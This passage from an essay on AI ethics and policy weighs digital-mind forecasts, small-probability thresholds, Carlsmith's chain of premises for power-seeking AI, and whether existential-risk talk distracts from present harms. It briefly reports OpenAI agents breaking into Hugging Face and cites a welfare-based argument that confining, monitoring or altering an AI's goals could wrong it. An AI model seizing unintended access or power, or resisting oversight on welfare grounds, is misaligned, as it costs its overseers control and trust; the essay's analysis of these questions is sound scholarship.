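People who study the subject mostly give much higher figures. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems with subjective experience. Participants were asked to count only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, which is more than Sebo and Long require. The median participant gave digital minds a 90% chance of being possible in principle and a 73% chance of ever being created. The median chance that one would exist by the end of 2025 was only 4.5%, but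 for 2030 it was 20% and for 2040 it was 40%. It reached 50% for the middle of the century and 65% for the end.

The figure for 2030 is 200 times Sebo and Long's 0.1% threshold, but the sample was not representative. It consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Most had some connection to communities that already take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism. The digital-minds researchers' median for 2040 was 50.5%, while the forecasters' was 15%, though seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion. The survey is also not entirely independent of Sebo and Long's paper, because one participant used its threshold as a starting point for 2030.

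Even if the group's estimate were twenty times too high, the chance by 2030 would be 1%, ten times the threshold. Caviola and Saad also cite a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034.

The forecasts depend heavily on AI timelines. Participants' median estimate of the chance that a digital mind would come before AGI was 27.5%, and several based their dates on when they expected AGI. Someone who is sure that AGI must come first, and who gives it a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, cannot consistently give digital minds more than a 5% chance by then. A longer timeline could therefore reduce the 20% estimate considerably and still leave it far above one in a thousand.

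Participants also expected digital minds to multiply quickly. Their median estimate was that, if the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds would have the welfare capacity of a billion people within five years of its creation. Laws change more slowly than that, and according to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, Sebo wants people to start thinking now about what governments might have to do.

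### Is the threshold too low?

Giving moral consideration to things that feel nothing has drawbacks. Caviola and Saad note that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and others worry that concern for AI would come at people's expense, and that Véliz worries it would let those responsible for algorithmic harms escape accountability. Sebo and Long reply that treating someone as a thing is generally worse than the reverse, and point out that people have a long history of overlooking the minds of animals. They would limit the drawbacks by giving unlikely minds less weight, so that the interests of a being with a 10% chance of being conscious would count for a tenth as much.

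Even with this discount, AI systems could carry great moral weight if there were enough of them. If a billion systems each had a human's capacity for welfare and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, together they would count for as much as a million people. Safety measures could also become hard to justify. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad argue that confining an AI system, watching it constantly and altering its goals could seriously wrong it if it merits moral consideration. They too extend that consideration to any system with a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own, and they recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems.

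The threshold might also require almost nothing. Sebo and Long give the example of a being with a one-in-forty chance of moral standing and an action with a one-in-forty chance of harming it if it has that standing. The overall chance of harm is one in 1,600, which is below their threshold of one in a thousand, so on a threshold view people might be free to ignore it. If a being's chance of consciousness were exactly one in a thousand, people could ignore nearly every risk to it, because any doubt about whether an action would harm it would bring the chance of harm below the threshold. The duty will therefore have much practical effect only if the chance of consciousness is well above Sebo and Long's minimum.

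Others doubt that anyone can estimate such small chances. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to treat their probability as zero. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a 0.1% chance of machine consciousness from a 0.01% chance. But if the evidence cannot distinguish 0.01% from 5% either, rounding down to zero could be a serious mistake.

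### Pascal's mugging

People who favour thresholds often want to avoid a problem that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

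Pascal obviously shouldn't pay the mugger, but it is hard to say where his reasoning goes wrong. However small a probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh it. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without magic. A stranger in a pub tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

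In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death, because they would keep paying for gambles that almost never succeed.

Ignoring small chances also has strange results. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If the largest prize is $1,999, there are 2,001 equally likely results, each with a chance of less than one in 2,000. The game pays $999 on average, and the player can lose only a dollar. But someone who ignored every result less likely than one in a thousand would ignore all of them and see no reason to play. Someone could likewise dismiss a 5% risk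 of an AI catastrophe by dividing it into a hundred detailed scenarios and ignoring each one. Pruss wants to amend the rule of ignoring small chances rather than abandon it.

The rule also needs a threshold. Suppose someone is certain to receive a good year of life and may repeatedly accept a swap that makes the prize ten times as good but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.99. Each swap looks attractive, but after 688 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in a thousand. Someone whose threshold is one in a thousand must refuse the last swap, although it offers ten times as much for almost the same chance. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call views on which we should refuse such a swap "timid" and views on which we should always accept "reckless", and argue that both have serious problems. Anyone who rejects both has to deny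 that if each prospect is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

A 5% chance of catastrophe is far larger than the one-in-10-quadrillion chance in Pascal's mugging, so concern about AI is not automatically a case of it. The two are more alike when one person considers only the difference she can make. If the risk is 5% and her grant would reduce it by a thousandth of its size, she has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A rule of ignoring chances that small would also imply that most people shouldn't bother voting. It seems more sensible to apply the threshold to the danger itself, or to what everyone working on it could achieve together.

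### Thorstad on the size of the prize

Some arguments for reducing existential risk resemble the mugger's offer in another way, because they rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high have less reason than they suppose to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

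Suppose each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Surviving this century is then worth

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*.

Work that reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because if humanity faces a 20% risk every century, it probably will not last long afterwards. If the work instead reduced the risk by one percentage point, it would be worth one century when *r* is 1% but only a twentieth of a century when *r* is 20%.

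The result changes if humanity is in what philosophers call a time of perils, when the risk is high but will soon become very low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000 centuries, so removing this century's risk is worth 200. Someone who expects well-designed AI to protect humanity from every later danger is assuming something like this. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported, but his conclusion requires more than doubt, because even a 10% chance that the hypothesis is true makes removing this century's risk worth about 21 centuries on average.

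In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad finds other errors in these estimates, such as confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over humanity's whole future. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a century, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be about one in 22,000, and removing a single danger now would hardly change that. He also says that estimates often ignore other risks and changes in population. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. If that is right, the case for protecting the far future does not depend on tiny probabilities.

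Thorstad's objections matter less to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. He concedes in *High risk, low reward* that reducing existential risk may still be valuable. Reducing the chance that everyone dies this decade by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations.

### Carlsmith's chain

Whether 5% is a reasonable probability for an AI catastrophe is a separate question. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for one kind of catastrophe into six premises about what would happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true.

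| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
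| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total was about 5%, which Carlsmith revised to more than 10% in 2022.

Small disagreements compound in such a chain. If one person rates each of the first five premises ten percentage points higher than Carlsmith did, and another rates each ten points lower, their totals are 12% and 1.8%. Neither would find the other's view of any single premise outrageous, but the first total is more than six times the second. Reviewers of the report disagreed much more than that. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, while Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a total of at least 77%, nearly four million times as high.

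Splitting a risk into a long chain of steps can also make it look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, and forget that the later steps are more likely in a world where the earlier ones have happened. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. Carlsmith's total covers only one kind of AI catastrophe by one date, not every danger from AI.

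The chain shows that advanced AI is much more likely than catastrophe. Most surveyed experts think that AGI is more likely than not this century, a probability far above any of the thresholds discussed here. But if Carlsmith had treated his first premise as certain, his total would have risen only from 5% to 8%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. More specific scenarios are even less likely. If one catastrophe in fifty happened through a coup at a particular company, then using Carlsmith's 5%, the chance of that scenario would be one in a thousand.

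### Where evidence can help

Evidence bears on some of these premises more than others. Researchers can test whether AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was some evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, though the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. Engineers can also examine whether a system has feedback loops or a global workspace. But this won't tell them whether a global workspace is enough for consciousness, since the rival theories disagree about what would count as evidence. That question isn't about values either, so people may have to act without an answer.

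The choice of threshold depends mostly on values. No experiment can show whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of wronging a being should count, how much people should give up to avoid it, or whether future people matter as much as those alive now. Two people who agree on every probability in this section could still disagree about all three. But the difference between their thresholds matters only for risks that fall between the two. If one ignores anything below one in a thousand and the other ignores anything below one in a million, both must still consider a 5% risk.

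Considering a risk does not always mean spending money on it. In the trustees' original example, work on the future harm was worth 200 units multiplied by the harm's probability, while work on the present harm was worth 40. A 5% probability is fifty times Sebo and Long's threshold, but it makes work on the future harm worth only 10 units.

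## Whether concern about future AI draws attention from present harms

The trustees have a fixed budget, so spending more on future AI leaves less for present harms. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce too, and many critics similarly think talk of existential risk uses up public attention. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made it too.

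The complaint that future AI draws attention from present harms could mean that people who hear about future risks worry less about present ones. It could also mean that news organisations cover present harms less, that researchers and funders move away from them, or that legislators neglect them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the public might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while the foundation that paid for auditing it moves its money elsewhere.

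### What readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

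Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate risks, relative to the control group. The *P*-values, which Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, give the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

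| Rating of immediate risks | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (*P* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (*P* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (*P* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

Only one of the six results suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a result that narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 level. It did not recur in June. The uncorrected *P*-value for June implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the true effect is unlikely to be a drop as large as May's, though it could be a very small one. In every group, participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

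The claim about individuals is therefore the weakest of the four, at least in the short run. But the participants answered right after reading five headlines, and years of alarming news might affect them differently. They could also give both kinds of risk a nine, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they focus on the ratings in their article.

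*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each pick the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The experts disagreed a good deal, and their leading concerns do not divide neatly into present and future ones. Adding a question like this to the end of Hoes and Gilardi's study would make it a harder test of distraction, because participants would have to choose between risks.

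In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which is a more careful claim than the title of her article. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and takes the experiments to show that the whole distraction claim is false. The experiments did not measure budgets or parliamentary agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

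### The argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the complaint in a sentence or two, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that seems to lie behind it. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves
- it lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks
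- it leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

A further premise holds that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is doing today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that concern about future AI draws attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about future AI. Executives influenced policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and those in tobacco and energy generally played down the dangers of their products. Companies have also responded publicly to present harms. When Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians have also kept legislating on present harms. In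 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also reject the premise that connects these effects to distraction, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. An investor can fund work on both kinds of risk, and rules for current systems may also reduce later dangers, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also suggest. But they concede that a company could cause some distraction if it spoke only of systems in the distant future and played down current harms. There may also be trade-offs between remedies, since removing biased and toxic material from training data might not reduce existential risk.

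The reconstruction rightly puts the burden on those who say that one debate has harmed another to show how. But some of the replies are weaker than others. To argue that OpenAI was not using existential risk as a distraction, Swoboda and colleagues cite whistleblowers' allegations that it used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. But a company could speak freely about superintelligence while keeping quiet about its own products. Newsom's veto shows that a bill failed, but legislators had still spent months on it. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

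### The news

Warnings about extinction from AI certainly received news coverage. In May 2023 many leading researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, notes that the subject had been discussed in the White House and Downing Street. But this does not show which stories the coverage replaced. A report on extinction might take the place of one about biased software or one about an unrelated subject, such as football.

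Swoboda and colleagues cite search data suggesting that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after the warnings about extinction began. But search data don't measure what editors print. ChatGPT had also made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, so interest in its present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. A more relevant test would compare the number of news stories about present harms, such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, before and after the statement.

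### Research money and people

Much of the research evidence concerns how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. By counting keywords, they classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

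The camps are less closed than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that links between the fields depend on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. Their evidence on distance is stronger, since five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

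AI ethics and AI safety researchers also rarely argue with each other in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields, then checked all the unusual cases and a sample of the rest. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field, and three quarters of the ethics papers did not mention safety research. Only 32 papers were aimed at discrediting the other field, and this was about four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers.

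The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research does not show that one displaces the other. If anything, it counts slightly against the idea that safety research takes people from ethics, because a specialist in reinforcement learning who works on controlling AI agents would probably not otherwise have studied discrimination law. The two fields could still compete for the same grants, even if they never cite each other.

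The best evidence of a shift comes from companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that arise when models are in use, such as bias, declined. The claim about research is therefore the best supported of the four, since a company does have to divide a limited research staff.

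Concern about existential risk may not be the cause, however. Alignment also makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid racist remarks, which helps sell the product and can reduce a present harm. A company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that a product it already sells is biased. Blaming concern about existential risk would require showing that it motivated the researchers.

Philanthropic funding for work on present harms has not obviously declined. In 2021, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, soon after the statement on extinction, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. The grant figures that Karthikeyan and Boudourides collected also favoured work on bias, though the figures did not cover existential risk.

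### What laws and declarations contain

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest statement of the claim that concern about future AI draws governments' attention from present harms. It describes a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the speculative risks that dominate influential agendas, especially those of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. It reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms into fourteen categories, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Some of these harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who label training data, are easy to overlook because they build up indirectly. Many fall on people who already have little power and are seldom represented at summits.

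The review shows that the literature on harms is broad. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not analyse the summit's or the G7's documents in the same way, so they measured only one side of the gap. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct lists harmful bias, discrimination and violations of privacy among the risks developers should consider, along with weapons and self-replicating models. Roytburg and Miller similarly complain that the first International AI Safety Report largely neglected bias, but the report has a section on it.

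The table gives one or two provisions from each of four texts that governments produced after the alarm of 2023.

| Text | On advanced AI | On present harms |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Developers must report on the training and testing of very large models | The Labor Department must advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI |
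| Bletchley Declaration, from the British summit, November 2023 | Warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models | Says that fairness, bias and privacy need attention |
| European Union's AI Act, 2024 | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models | Bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks | No provision on bias or discrimination |

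Biden's executive order on AI does not fit the distraction claim well, because alarm about advanced AI helped to produce it and it still dealt with hiring. By contrast, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's law was mainly about products such as hiring software. Negotiators later added rules on general-purpose models without removing the rest.

The summit fits the claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered effects on society, such as bias and threats to elections. The summit lasted two days and had a limited number of sessions, so these topics did compete for time. The organisers had said beforehand that they would leave bias and misinformation to other international bodies and to national governments. This is reasonable if those bodies act, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues could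 fairly reply that the summit attracted the publicity and the heads of government.

California shows why reading a single law is not enough. SB 53 does not address discrimination, but two weeks after signing it Newsom signed another law requiring companies that offer chatbot companions to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The same day, he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. The veto was a defeat for people concerned about present harms, but he objected to the burden on businesses and did not mention future catastrophe.

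### When the present or the economy comes first

Other concerns could also draw attention from catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he argued that it might hold back California's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could be just as dangerous. These concerns delayed preparation for a catastrophe, though only by a year, and the law that followed, SB 53, was weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

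Governments can also set aside both kinds of concern in favor of growth. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended both the reports on large models and the instruction about hiring. At the Paris summit the following month, JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. A government that wants less regulation may therefore set back people worried about biased software and people worried about superintelligence more than either group sets back the other.

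Campaigners may also have a reason to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about it have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, so they know the problem well but have a professional interest in the answer. If campaigners took this advice, the public might support audits and reporting rules that would help with later risks too. It might equally support only measures against the harms in the message, and put off dealing with a loss of control.

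### How to find out

Stable funding for work on present harms does not show that concern about future AI displaced nothing, because that funding might otherwise have grown. In a hypothetical case, a foundation spent $10 million a year on present harms before 2023 and still does, but has added a $4 million programme on existential risk. If similar foundations without such a programme raised their yearly spending on present harms from $10 million to $12 million over the same period, the new programme probably displaced $2 million a year. Swoboda and colleagues' evidence that attention to present harms has not fallen has the same weakness.

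A proper study of funding would compare foundations that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not, and would include the grant applications both groups rejected. To study talent, researchers could follow people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place on an AI safety fellowship, since the two groups should be much alike. If the rejected applicants mostly went on to study bias or surveillance, the fellowships would be drawing people away from work on present harms. If most of them took ordinary software jobs, the fellowships would be increasing the number of people who work on the harms of AI.

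Laws are harder to study because there are fewer of them. American states offer the best chance for a comparison, since some legislatures have debated bills on catastrophic risk and others have not. Researchers could compare how many bills on hiring software, surveillance or chatbots each group passed before and after those debates, and how many hours its committees spent on them. They would need to account for states like California, which are likely to pass more AI laws of every kind because they have many AI companies and large legislative staffs.

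## Whether advanced AI is inevitable, and what would follow

Legislators who debate a bill on catastrophic risk usually assume that a law could make some difference, but some people doubt it. If advanced AI is coming whatever governments do, there is little point in asking whether anyone should build it, and people might as well ask who will build it and how carefully. "AI is inevitable" can mean several things, though, and most of them leave open whether anyone should build it.

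### Four claims

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean any of the following:

1. People can build it.
2. Someone will build it unless the builders coordinate.
3. Someone will build it whatever anyone does.
4. Someone will build it by a given date.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the historian Alex Roland's image that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) criticizes most discussion of how to align AGI with human values for taking the decision to build AGI for granted. It argues from evolution that general intelligence may not be valuable in the long run, so people who want to build AGI should have to justify doing so. It does not conclude that governments should ban AGI.

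If the second claim is true, whether to build advanced AI is still an open question, but companies and governments have to answer it together because no single company can. Until they agree, each has to decide what to do. The question is closed only if the third claim is true, because nobody can have a duty to prevent something that can't be prevented. The remaining questions would be how to build advanced AI, who should build it and how everyone else should prepare. The fourth claim affects the timing, but it doesn't imply the third, since a forecaster may expect AGI by 2035 because she thinks governments will choose not to stop it.

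People often start with evidence for the second claim, such as the rivalry between companies, and then assert the third. They drop the "unless", much as Nordmann's ethicists dropped the "if". Even a very high probability does not make an outcome inevitable. A forecaster might give AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2050 under present policies, but think a treaty would reduce this to 75%. She could reasonably call AGI very likely and still campaign for the treaty.

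### The claim in hearings and essays

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She picked out passages, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they build American values into it.

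William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of experts' calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out laws that would slow AI down. She also points out that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules might stall it.

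These remarks do not all make the same claim. Dally was talking about algorithms that researchers had already published. Nobody can take those back, but we can infer little from this about systems that nobody has built. Blumenthal's gold rush is closer to the second claim, and a senator can do something about a shortage of law enforcers. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most capable models, so he supported fairly strong regulation even though he doubted that a pause would happen.

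Leach's evidence that the idea of inevitability was present in the hearings is stronger than her evidence for where senators got it. She says industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators took them up, but Booker mentioned the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. She also relies on representative quotations rather than counts, so it is hard to tell how often anyone disagreed. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause.

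*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how the wording of two essays by company leaders makes some arrangements seem natural and leaves others out. The essays are Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both published in autumn 2024. Barkett found that both men distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, present AGI as the next stage of history, mention risks without changing their outlook, and make companies like their own seem indispensable. Altman, for example, moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett thinks this makes decisions by particular companies and investors look like a fact of nature.

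Some of his examples are weaker than others. Altman says that the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", but people could withhold all three. Barkett also quotes a line from Amodei that includes the words "if not inevitably", but that line is about the spread of democracy and the rule of law. Amodei is clearer near the start of his essay, where he writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything, because market forces drive it. He adds that people can do much more to change the risks. This comes close to the third claim, but market forces do not justify that claim, since governments have often restricted markets.

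Barkett acknowledges that his method cannot show how the essays affected readers. Two essays are also a small sample. Rival companies that need the same investors may well describe the future in similar ways.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and critics of present harms all treat AI's path as settled. They examined one manifesto from each group. In two of the three cases, their evidence counts against this claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, wants an "off switch" for AI development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Neither demand would make sense if the outcome were fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite an earlier study, which found that government papers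 from China, the United States, France and Germany describe AI as inevitable. Governments that believe AI is inevitable have a reason to invest in it, so the prediction may be partly self-fulfilling.

### The case for careful developers

AI companies have a better argument than the one about the genie. Anthropic makes it in the constitution it published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave. The company thinks AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front than to leave that position to others. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026) reported this as the view that building powerful AI is unavoidable, although Anthropic presents that only as a condition.

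The argument requires only that powerful AI is coming regardless of what *Anthropic* does, so it does not need the third claim. The constitution also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, so it seems to accept that people could have done otherwise.

A careful company that builds leading AI systems can study the most capable models, which may have dangers that weaker ones lack. It can also show that a precaution is affordable, so that customers and governments expect it of every company. Officials are more likely to listen to a company that builds leading systems than to one that has stopped building them. If a less careful company would otherwise take its place, refusing to take part could make everyone less safe.

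Whether this works depends on how careful the company can be while staying at the front. It has to raise money and release models about as often as its rivals, and its own staff judge whether its precautions are good enough. It may also make its rivals go faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" and rushed out competing products. In a hypothetical example, a careful company's research cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the added competition brings advanced AI forward by two years. If losing those two years of preparation raises the chance by three percentage points, to 11%, people would have been safer without the company.

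### Glover's chemist

Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In Glover's example, a scientist considers a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same.

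Glover judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he cannot simply dismiss the excuse. Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference. The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this reply because a full description of the scientist's act would have to mention that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if he alone did. Following the test can also be dangerous if people ignore what others will actually do. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

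Anthropic could say the same to people who want it to stop alone. But Glover thinks the scientist should look harder at the other effects of his choice. If he refuses, he can do useful research instead, whereas the person who replaces him might not have done useful work otherwise. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects will sometimes be too small to matter, for instance if the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and can find no other work. A leading AI company's refusal, by contrast, would be news around the world, and its researchers could easily find other jobs, although some would probably go to its rivals.

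Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's choice affects the next person's. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. One company's decision to speed up could start such a spiral, and a decision to slow down might start one in the other direction. Nobody can say in advance how many companies it would take to start one.

Sometimes a person's share of a harm is too small for anyone to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

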